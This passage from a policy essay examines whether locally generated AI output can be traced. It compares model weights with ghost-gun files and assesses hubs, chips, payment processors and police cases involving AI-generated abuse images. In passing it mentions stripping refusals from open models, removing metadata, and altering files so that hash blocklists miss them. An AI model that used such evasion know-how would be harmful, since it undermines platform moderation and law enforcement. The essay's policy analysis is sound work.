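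If she had given the model to only three friends, she could name them, much as the first buyer of a gun can often say who has it now. The trace would then be about as useful as a gun trace that leads to a straw purchaser.

### Easy routes and old stock

The comparison holds well in one respect. Most people take the easiest route, so rules for a few suppliers can affect many users. Gun kits attracted people who would never have made a frame from a block of metal. State officials still go after large suppliers. Law360's *New Jersey AG Targets Pa. Ghost Gun Kit Seller* reported in July 2026 that New Jersey had sued a Pennsylvania man, alleging that he is one of the largest suppliers of products for making ghost guns. Local AI users also depend heavily on a few developers and hubs, and many would probably accept a marked model if it was the first one they found.

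Gomes warns that if a law closes the monitored route without offering a good substitute, people may move to foreign providers and informal sources, where authorities see less. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey is good evidence that people evade bans. But the employees were using public services, which often keep records, so they may have been choosing convenience over secrecy. The survey didn't cover local models, so it can't show how many people would switch to them.

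New rules also tend not to cover what people already have. Printer bans in New York and California will leave existing machines in use, just as any marking rule for AI would leave old models on people's hard drives. The AI problem lasts longer in one way, because a stock of unmarked gun kits shrinks as people build them, while an unmarked model can be used any number of times.

### Would a court treat weights as speech?

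A US law that restricted the publication of model weights, or required a mark in them, would probably face the same First Amendment challenge as New Jersey's law on gun files. First Amendment protection may differ between a model's weights and the text it writes.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the First Amendment covers AI outputs because the government could otherwise dictate what AI systems may and must say. A compulsory watermark would be a mild example of dictating what they must say. The law professor Salib thinks AI outputs deserve only the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

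Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, prints the source code of a tiny model next to its weights. Anyone with basic programming knowledge can follow the code, but the weights are a block of numbers that even an expert can't interpret by reading. Rozenshtein concludes that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also treat sharing weights as conduct rather than speech.

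The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files supports the same conclusion for most downloads. Krause distinguished source code from object code, the machine-language version that computers run, and weights are closer to object code. The code's use and purpose also matter, and most people download weights to make a computer generate something. Krause compared code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts as products because pilots use them as tools. That comparison fits a model that drafts emails fairly well.

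A researcher who sends weights to a colleague to check a published result would have a better claim to speech protection. The Second Circuit accepted in the DVD case that even object code can be speech when programmers exchange it. Krause's test depends on the particular use, so a court could treat a file as speech when one researcher sends it to another and as a product when a hub sends the same file to a million customers.

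Supporters of protection can also argue that weights are information. Blackman (2020), in *The Right to Code and Share Arms*, made this argument for gun files, citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision on a law restricting pharmacies' sale of data on doctors' prescriptions. Krause replied that the Court had assumed the data was a mere commodity and had struck down the law because it discriminated between buyers and targeted a marketing message.

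The pending Supreme Court petition could change the test without giving model weights much more legal protection. Blackman and Flores argue that gun files don't run by themselves and need further software and human judgment, which is also true of weights. But they draw the line at whether code communicates with people. An engineer can study a gun part by opening its design file, whereas someone who opens a weights file sees billions of numbers. Even if Defense Distributed wins, a lower court could still decide that weights communicate nothing to a human reader.

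The strongest argument for protecting weights is that they help to make text, whereas a gun file helps to make a gun. This argument holds even if nobody reads the weights. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Zvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks it should count for a lot that the technology is a language model, and urges lawyers to look beyond the slogan that code is speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, although these materials aren't speech themselves. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this point, that a ban on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, as a ban on selling a video game would, but replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That reply is weaker for someone who wants to write without a company keeping a copy.

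Even if the First Amendment covers weights, the government may still be able to restrict them, as it did with the DVD program. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told the Commerce Department that rules on open models may have to be tailored to satisfy the First Amendment.

Recording who downloads a model is less restrictive than banning the model, so it should be easier to justify, but it could still be challenged. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back foreign communist mail until the addressee asked for it, because having to ask would deter people from reading it. If weights count as speech, or as a tool needed for speech, opponents of compulsory identity checks at a hub could make a similar argument.

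### Five tests of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that users can't easily avoid, run by few enough parties that a rule can bind them. The gun cases suggest five tests for whether a chokepoint can support tracing. The table applies them to gun frames sold in kits and to the four candidate chokepoints in local AI.

| Test | Frame sold in a kit | Weights | Graphics card | Software | Hub account |
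|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | Few developers, but any user can pass on copies | Yes | No | Yes, for the largest hubs |
| Repeated need | One per gun | Once per model | Once every few years | Free updates | Once per model |
| Hard to copy | Yes, until people could print one | No | Yes | No | No, because the user can copy the file |
| Misuse distinguishable from lawful use | Partly | No | No | No | No |
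| Record names a person | The first buyer | Only with a different mark in each copy | The buyer, with no link to the output | No | The downloader, linked to the output only by a unique mark |

A rule is enforceable when there are few suppliers, because an inspector can visit a dozen companies but not a million homes. A new rule has an effect sooner when people need the regulated item repeatedly. Someone who builds ten guns from kits needs ten frames, so a rule on frames will affect their next purchase. But a fraudster who already has a suitable model never has to return to the hub.

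If something is easy to copy, tracing it can lead police to the wrong person, as in the example of the woman whose model spread online. Easy copying also undermines the advantage of having few suppliers, because every user can become a supplier. Graphics cards are hard to copy, but a record of who bought a card can't identify the author of an email, because the email has no connection to the card.

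No candidate control point in local AI separates misuse from lawful use. A copier can detect a banknote, but a request for a polite email about an overdue invoice looks the same whether it comes from a supplier or a fraudster, and so does the model download that made the request possible. Gun sellers can't predict what a buyer will do either, but they can check whether the law bars that person from owning a gun. Model hubs could run a similar check only if legislators first decided who may not have a program that writes text.

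## Model releases, model hubs and consumer hardware as control points

Anyone who runs AI at home depends on the developer that published the model, the company that made the chip and, usually, a hub that stores the model. The five tests from the gun comparison help show how useful a control on each of these suppliers would be.

### The decision to release

A developer can publish a model's weights, delay publishing them, or keep the model on its own servers permanently. Few organisations can afford to train a capable model, so a rule for developers would bind few parties. But a developer releases each model only once, and nobody can undo the release.

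Access to a hosted model can be cut off and restored within a month because every request goes through servers that the company or its partners control. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). By July 6 the department had withdrawn the order, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen.

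Even the developer of a published model can delete only its own copy. In August 2024 Runway, one of the companies behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleted version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. Other users who had the file uploaded it again.

Limiting a release to trusted people can fail too. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA language model only to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta had a list of approved applicants, but it could not get the leaked weights back.

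Delaying a model's release limits misuse only until somebody else publishes a similar model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for nine months because it feared misuse. Two recent computer science graduates used about $50,000 worth of computing to make their own version, which they published in August, and OpenAI released the original in November. A delay of a few months can still help defenders against hacking. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws may stay ahead of attackers who use open ones.

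Before publishing a model, a developer can also test how much harm it could do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this copy stayed below its threshold for high risk. Users can remove a model's refusals after release, and Hugging Face listed over 6,000 versions altered this way in May 2026, according to an NPR report that drew on the research centre NCITE. Some researchers therefore filter material about biological weapons out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. NPR describes the early results as promising, but filtering out the ability to write a persuasive email would ruin the model.

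Thousands of people can also build their own models from a single release. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that the number of deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub for image models, rose sharply in August 2024, when the open image generator Flux came out. Most were probably LoRA adapters, small add-on files that teach an existing model a new face or style, since 80% of the Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" were of this type. A rule on releases would bind the company that made Flux, but not the people who make add-ons.

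### What hubs know about downloaders

Hugging Face lets people download most models without an account. Its servers receive a network address and a time with each download. The public download count is based on requests for files, so one person can add to it many times.

According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, anyone can access a model without a request by default, but its author can require users to request access. Users must then log in and share their username and email address, and the author can add further questions. The site approves every request automatically unless the author chooses to review them. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes a list that a dataset's author can download, with each applicant's username, profile name, email address and time of request.

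A gate therefore creates only a weak record of who downloaded a model. Hugging Face does not check the profile name against an identity document, and an email address takes a minute to create. The record also covers only downloads of the gated copy. Meta's licence allows people to pass on its Llama models, and some users have republished them on Hugging Face without the gate, so someone who wants to avoid giving a name can download one of those copies.

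Hubs know more about uploaders, who need an account and often have a reputation or a business to protect. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models on eight hubs and found 23,947 whose makers advertised them for uses that at least one hub's rules forbid or restrict. This broad definition covers models that imitate copyrighted cartoon characters or produce sexualised poses. Only 935 offered the likeness of a real person. About 7,400 accounts made the 23,947 models, and 14 of those accounts made more than 100 each.

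Some of these makers run businesses. Wang and colleagues linked 668 of the models to one operation through a shared order form with prices and a shared list of 914 completed commissions. An investigator could follow the payments and accounts behind such a business.

Identity checks on uploaders would do better on the five tests than checks on downloaders. There are far fewer uploaders, they return repeatedly, and a hub can inspect what they publish. *Deepfakes on Demand* suggests that hubs could require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. But uploader records would identify the person who made the model, and a victim usually wants to know who used it.

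Wang and colleagues found four model makers who had pasted a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases into their model descriptions. The makers can find unauthorised copies by searching the web for the phrases, which may also prompt strictly moderated sites to delete those copies. Anyone who copies the model file without the description avoids both effects.

### What happened to the models Civitai removed

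*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the model hub Civitai and found that 33,804 of them, about 15%, were add-ons tailored to imitate real people. Civitai banned such models in May 2025.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models. Volunteers had organised on Discord to save what they could, and had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Because searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them, the volunteers built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model by its old name, old address or hash.

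On these figures, about one in ten deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months, so the ban seems to have made most of the models harder to find. But it could not remove copies people had already downloaded, and volunteers were still uploading more of the models when 404 Media published its article.

Hugging Face responded slowly. Transformer sent the company links to the models it had found for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face removed some of them but left others online, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most.

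Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern a year later. CivArchive, a model index with no published content policy, listed 8,318 of the models they studied. Civitai had already removed 997 of these, about 12%, but people could still get them through CivArchive. The index also grew suddenly on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

CivArchive keeps many of its files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues followed its links to 3,820 files there, which only 424 accounts had uploaded. About 80% of the collections that held these files had a missing or empty description, so users and moderators could not easily tell what was in them.

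The archive is vulnerable because it depends on one host. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share the hashes of models they remove, which would let Hugging Face block an exact copy of a file that Civitai had deleted, even if it had been renamed. The volunteers' website also relies on hashes, so the method works on the files they saved. An uploader could defeat it by changing one number in the file, which changes the hash. This is easy for one file, but someone would have to do it for thousands and update the index each time.

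Removal works less well when a hub has to guess a model's purpose. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found more than 29,000 results on Civitai and Hugging Face for words used as code for abusive models. Many of these words also have innocent uses, so deleting every match would remove a lot of harmless work.

### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai tightened its rules partly because of outside pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported on the April 2025 rules, which banned several kinds of sexual content and depictions of self-harm. Civitai then lost its card processor and paused card payments from May 23, so users could no longer buy the site's currency or start memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The ban on models of real people followed, and Civitai attributed it partly to new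 laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

State officials have tried to use the same pressure. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to find sellers of tools for making sexual deepfakes and remove them from the companies' networks, a request quoted in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

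Payment companies do well on three of the tests because there are few of them, a commercial hub needs them every day, and nobody can copy a card network. They can also change a hub's behaviour within weeks, whereas the marking laws took years to come into force. However, they can't put this pressure on a volunteer archive that sells nothing, because it has no card processor. The pressure also creates no record of people who download models for free, so it reduces the supply of tools without helping anyone trace their use.

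Pressure from card companies also raises the question of who should decide what is allowed. Card companies are not courts, and their customers may have no way to appeal. Some of the material that Civitai banned in April was probably lawful in many countries. Supporters of the pressure can reply that a company may choose its customers, and that legislatures had left the tools legal. Britain has since voted to outlaw one type of tool.

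### The UK offence for abuse tools

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) will make it a crime in England and Wales to make, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", which means a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The thing can be a program, a file or a service, so the offence covers an add-on for an ordinary image model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) states that models optimised for this purpose were not previously illegal in the UK.

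Prosecutors won't have to do the hardest part of tracing, which is connecting a particular picture to a particular computer, because having the tool is enough for the offence. Some American states similarly ban possession of guns without serial numbers. Police still need a reason to search the computer.

It also separates misuse from lawful use better than any control on general-purpose models does, because the definition depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. An ordinary image model seems to fall outside the definition, even if a criminal could misuse one. Courts may have to settle harder cases, such as a pornographic model whose maker knew people were using it to create images of children.

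The Act protects anyone who received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for long, or who had no reason to suspect what it was. A hub commits no offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it knows. Like California's rule on unmarked models, this gives hubs little reason to look for such files themselves. But if a journalist sent a hub a list of them, the hub would have to remove them all promptly to keep its protection.

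The offence is not yet in force. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, and the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that only a first group of provisions took effect on June 29. The official text still marks section 72 as prospective, so prosecutors must rely on older offences, such as making or possessing the images themselves.

### National controls on models

Governments can also treat models as exports. On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the proposals cover running a restricted model on machines overseas, but not accessing one through a website, app or API. Technology already public through an open-source release or academic paper would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified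 licences.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an analysis from the Chinese magazine South Reviews, reports that a model's core technology becomes restricted if the model took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the size limit. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt because anyone can already download them, but ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt because Baidu kept its weights private.

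The proposals would barely affect local generation. A model with 27 billion parameters, about the largest that fits on an RTX 4090, is roughly 74 times smaller than the size limit. According to the same analysis, lightweight models running on a user's own device fall outside the controls.

Developers must already register some transfers while the Chinese government finishes the rules. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account's assurance that AI companies can carry on with their commercial plans. Registration has not stopped either company so far, but it gives Beijing a chance to block a release.

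In July, Chinese officials discussed further restrictions that might have covered open-weight models as well as closed ones, according to RANE. The law firm Baker McKenzie writes in *A Shifting AI Policy Landscape* that China seems to be considering keeping "good-enough" models open while restricting its most advanced ones. That would protect China's lead in the areas it cares about, but the models left open would still be enough for a fraudster with a gaming PC.

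A few developers in the United States and China make most of the models that home users want. Each government could control its own developers, but the two governments are rivals. If one stopped open releases, users could switch to the other country's models, so whichever government stopped first would lose influence.

### Export controls and location checks on chips

Chips are hard to copy, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has relaxed the rules at times. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department began to consider such licences case by case the next month. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that the controls had helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese rivals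 were finding ways around the controls.

The rules score a chip by its speed, roughly the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China. Below that level, the rules exempt chips that their makers did not design or market for data centres, which covers nearly all gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slower version for China that scores about 4,700.

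Export controls restrict where a chip can be sent, so they don't affect a person who buys a gaming card or a laptop in an American or European shop. The chip in a local user's computer is usually already in a country that is allowed to have it.

Chip smuggling has led politicians to propose location checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. If a chip that should be near a server in Singapore were in Beijing, some 4,500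 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 45 milliseconds.

In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in its chips. That December, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Buyers who distrust location checks may turn to another supplier, which is a serious problem for a policy that depends on foreign customers wanting American chips.

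Location checks would do little to help trace AI outputs even if every gaming card had them. Data centres stay online, but home users can disconnect their computers, and a government could not treat every offline computer as suspicious. More importantly, the check shows only where a chip is, not what it generated, so it could not distinguish a fraudster from an accountant in the same city.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

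A maker of gaming cards could instead try to restrict what the cards do. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when gamers struggled to find its cards because people were buying so many to earn the cryptocurrency ether. Earning ether, known as mining, meant repeating one calculation while reading from a large table in the card's memory. Nvidia announced in February that its new RTX 3060 would recognise this pattern and cut its mining speed by about half.

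The limiter relied on checks between the card's chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card). Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. In May, the company extended the limiter to newly made versions of three other cards. By August, mining programs could reach about 70% of full speed on limited cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. That September, Ethereum, the network behind ether, switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

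The limiter probably had some effect, because programmers took about fifteen months to defeat it completely, and for much of that time a limited card earned its owner less. Its effect on gamers is hard to measure, since cards stayed scarce and expensive through 2021 and became easier to buy in 2022 as cryptocurrency prices fell.

A limiter for AI would be harder to design than one for mining. Miners ran one known calculation that games didn't need, whereas AI models rely on the same multiplications that games use to sharpen their graphics. Nvidia also sells its cards partly on their ability to run AI. To detect misuse, the card would have to analyze the meaning of the text it was producing.

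Slowing the card would not help either. A home model that writes 40 tokens per second would finish a 200-token fraudulent email in 5 seconds, or in 10 seconds at half speed. Halving the speed hurt miners because their income depended on speed, but a fraudster who sends one careful email would hardly notice.

### The case for open weights, and irreversibility

The controls would also burden people who use open models for good reasons. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that open weights let anyone run a model outside the developer's app and adapt it to new uses. Researchers need this access to examine a model's internal calculations or test changes to its weights. Most research on weight-embedded watermarks used open models such as Llama and Qwen, so restricting releases would slow work that might make releases easier to trace.

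Open weights also let a hospital or law firm use AI without sending confidential files to a supplier. They increase competition too, since many companies can host the same model and undercut one another. Developers around the world have turned to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global*. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a developer who makes unrestricted models, told NPR that without such models a few large companies would decide what AI may discuss.

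The Commerce Department's order in June strengthens the case. Foreign customers of the blocked models depended on a decision by another country's government, while a business running an open model on its own computers would have kept working because the release can't be reversed. This permanence also helps scientists, who can repeat an experiment on the same open model years later, after a company has retired its hosted models.

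Critics reply that because an open release can't be undone, its mistakes are permanent too. If a hosted model turns out to help people build weapons, its developer can block the requests the same day. The developer of an open model can only publish a safer version, and people who want the dangerous ability will keep using the old one.

Supporters answer that each release should be judged by the risk it adds to what people can already get from search engines, closed services and earlier open models. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took a similar view in July 2024, when it recommended monitoring open models but not yet restricting them. This argument is convincing for a model that resembles several others already on the hubs, but much weaker for the first open model with a dangerous new ability, because that release adds the whole risk and removes the option of waiting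 for evidence.

It is too late for release controls to make fraudulent emails traceable. Models that write convincing business English are already on millions of computers, most without a watermark, and they will write as well in ten years as they do now. Stricter rules on future releases could still keep rarer abilities, such as finding new software flaws, on servers where a provider keeps a log.

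## Distribution platforms and police evidence after local generation

Someone who already has a model and a suitable computer no longer needs the developer, the model hub or the chip maker, but most harmful uses still involve other people. A fraudster has to reach a victim and collect the money, and a propagandist needs readers. Sending the output creates records at companies that had no part in making it, and the people who receive it can go to the police. The best public evidence of how these records and reports lead police to a suspect comes from prosecutions over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

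### Eight investigations into abuse images

The table draws on court records, police statements and news reports. Only the Nelson and Anderegg cases clearly involve software on the suspect's own computer.

| Case | First lead | Where the images were made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson | An offer to an undercover officer | Own computer | 18 years in prison |
| Anderegg | Instagram's report of images sent to a minor | Own laptop, according to prosecutors | Three charges remained in August 2026 |
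| Operation Cumberland | A website that sold access to images | Not stated | 25 arrests by February 2025 |
| Broadway | A report of uploads to an online account | An "AI platform" | 78 months |
| O'Connor | His own report about another man | Not stated | 70 months |
| Weber | An IT professional who saw his computer | A public AI platform | 25 years |
| Strahler | A victim's report of threatening messages | Not stated | Admitted sending the messages |
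| Koppenhaver | A café customer's report | An AI website | Convicted in June 2026 |

*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), an opinion from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin, gives the fullest account of a case involving local generation. In October 2023, Meta reported that a user of Instagram, which it owns, had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. In the same chat, the user had said he made them by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion, the open-weight image generator. Police linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and devices. Prosecutors allege that he had installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop and added components to produce sexual images.

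Investigators then found on the laptop much of what a hosted provider's log would have contained. According to the US Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, they recovered the prompts as well as the pictures. The Independent reports that, according to a court filing, his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them of child abuse. But police had no reason to search the laptop until he sent pictures to someone else.

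Hugh Nelson, who was sentenced by an English court in 2024, sold images that he made to order from photographs of real children. Like Anderegg, he revealed what he was doing by talking about it. Police caught him after he offered in a chat room to make an undercover officer a new character for £80.

Operation Cumberland shows how investigating one seller can lead police to many buyers. The main suspect, whom Danish police arrested in November 2024, ran a website to distribute images he had made with AI. Users paid a token sum online to get a password, according to Good Morning America. Police identified 273 suspects and searched 33 houses, and heise's *Europol strikes major blow against creators of AI-generated child porn* adds that they seized 173 items. Records of payments and password requests are the obvious way to trace such a site's customers.

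Danish police then told their Australian counterparts about two alleged subscribers, according to Jacobs (2025). Officers searched the men's homes, allegedly found abuse material on their devices and charged both with possession. Information from Europol, the EU's police agency, also led to an arrest in Banja Luka, according to the Council of Europe's *Operation “Cumberland”, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reported that Europol found the work "exceptionally challenging" because many countries had no law covering such images.

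Several cases began when a person noticed something suspicious, with no online service involved. Anthaney O'Connor contacted police in Alaska to report an airman's sexual interest in children. The messages he handed over prompted officers to search his own phone, where they found abuse images, some of them AI-generated, according to the US Department of Justice. Jeremy Weber's case started when an IT professional saw criminal activity on Weber's computer, according to the department. The investigation found that Weber had used pictures of about 32 women he knew. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported that police found more of Strahler's victims on his seized phone than they had first known about.

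Broadway's case moved more slowly. The clearing house for abuse reports received a tip about his uploads in April 2023, and police searched his home that December. They found more than 30,000 AI-generated files on nine devices, along with more than 8,600 other abuse images and videos, according to the US Department of Justice.

None of these accounts mentions a watermark. The closest equivalent was in the Koppenhaver case, where the US Department of Justice says that computer data from the images showed he had used an AI image website. The data helped prove how he made the images, but a café customer's report had already led police to him. In a separate New Mexico case, investigators noted an extra arm and inconsistent lighting in a picture, according to NM Political Report (2026). The man arrested in that case in 2026 has not been convicted. Flaws like these suggest that a picture is fake,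 but they don't show who made it.

The eight cases may not represent careful offenders. Europol (2026) found that people on dark-web forums mostly advise each other to run models only on their own machines and to remove metadata. Someone who follows that advice and then sends pictures to a stranger on Instagram can still be caught, as Anderegg was, but police have far fewer chances to catch someone who trades only with trusted contacts.

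### Whether private possession is a crime

Finding a person also matters less if the law doesn't allow a conviction. Anderegg asked the court to dismiss the charge of possessing obscene images, and the trial judge did so. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on August 25, 2026.

The court had to reconcile three Supreme Court decisions. In 1969, *Stanley v. Georgia* held that a state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In 1990, *Osborne v. Ohio* made an exception for abuse images of real children, because a ban protects the children producers exploit. In 2002, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* refused to extend that reasoning to computer-made images that involve no real child. The government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no actual child, so the court held that *Stanley* protected him.

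Prosecutors argued that realistic AI pictures have changed the problem because offenders may claim that photographs of real abuse are AI-generated, and investigators may waste time looking for children who don't exist. The judges had misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to today's technology, but they had to follow it because the Supreme Court had already rejected the same arguments. Two of them asked the Supreme Court for new guidance in a separate opinion, reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

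The ruling covers only possession at home and does not extend to images of real children. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and sending them to a minor, and the appeals court did not decide whether he had a right to make them in private. A federal court in Ohio took a different view in the case of Cody Prater, whom a jury convicted in February 2026. The judge held that the Constitution does not protect possessing or receiving obscene AI images of child abuse, according to the US Department of Justice.

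In the Seventh Circuit's three states, a person who keeps wholly invented images on an offline laptop is hard to find, and prosecutors can't win a conviction for possession alone. They therefore depend more on evidence that someone shared the output. Britain, by contrast, is introducing an offence of possessing a tool made for such images.

### What a platform can do with an unmarked picture

The labelling laws described earlier require large platforms to look for marks. A platform that receives an unmarked picture can still compare it with known images, estimate what it shows, and examine the account that sent it.

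To find known abuse images, a platform calculates a hash of each upload and compares it with a list of hashes from confirmed ones. Unlike the exact hashes used for model files, these hashes describe an image's broad pattern of light and dark, so a resized or compressed copy has nearly the same hash. One of the main lists belongs to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to the list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

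Hash matching can't find a new picture made on a home computer, because no analyst has seen it. Once somebody reports the picture and its hash is added to the list, platforms can find copies and check who uploaded it earliest, which may lead towards the person who made it. But an offender with a local model can make another picture whose hash isn't on the list.

Platforms check unfamiliar pictures with classifiers, programs trained on confirmed abuse images to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Suppose a platform receives 100 million pictures a day and 1,000 of them show abuse. A classifier that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000 would raise 800 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Staff couldn't sensibly review them all, and they shouldn't send them all to the police.

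A larger share of alerts is correct when the platform first looks at how accounts behave. Warning signs include an adult who messages many children, a device that has already had several banned accounts, and recipients who keep blocking the sender. Suppose these signs pick out accounts that sent 10,000 pictures, 100 of them abusive. The same classifier would then raise 80 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, but it would miss the 900 abusive pictures from accounts that looked normal.

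A false alert can do serious harm. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had flagged photographs a father took of his young son for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google would not restore his account.

When an American service learns of apparent abuse images, federal law requires it to tell the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received the tips about Anderegg and Broadway. NCMEC then notifies the local police, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin in *USA v. Peter Braun* (2025). The reports often include account details and network addresses. Since 2024, services have had to preserve the reported material for a year, much longer than AI companies usually keep their logs. The law doesn't require services to search for such images, but many large ones do.

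Police also monitor some networks themselves. The US Department of Justice reported a case, not involving AI, in which agents monitoring the file-sharing system BitTorrent found an IP address that led to a house in Virginia. Sharing an AI-generated file the same way would also expose the sender's IP address.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child abuse in 2025. The total rose by 14%, according to Jacques's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (2026), while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the charity counted both years in the same way, still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Under British law, 65% of the AI videos were in the most serious category, compared with 43% of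 other videos.

Reports containing AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (April 2026). The 491 reports were still only about one in 635 of those the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed. In October 2026 the charity announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to its *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

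Children are also reporting more suspected fakes. The IWF and the counselling service Childline run Report Remove, which lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be removed. It received 420 reports about suspected fakes in the first six months of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB, an English child-safeguarding body.

These figures cover only material that reaches the charity and that its staff recognise as AI-generated. The IWF says its analysts often identify a picture as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts, so some fakes probably pass as photographs. A lot of material also never reaches the analysts. Broadway's nine devices alone held almost four times as many AI-generated files as the IWF's 2025 total.

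Detecting whether an image is AI-generated matters even when it doesn't help to find the maker, because a real picture may show a child who needs rescuing. The IWF also warns of a "deepfake defence", in which an abuser claims that genuine evidence came from an AI. Proving that a photograph is authentic can then decide a case.

### Fraud and influence campaigns

Fraud has no equivalent of the hash list, because each message can be new and look like ordinary business correspondence. The evidence comes from the companies that carry the calls and transfer the money.

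In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Phone calls often pass through several companies, and each knows only which company handed it the call, so investigators traced the calls back from one company to the next. Within about two weeks, the state's attorney general had named a Texas company as the source.

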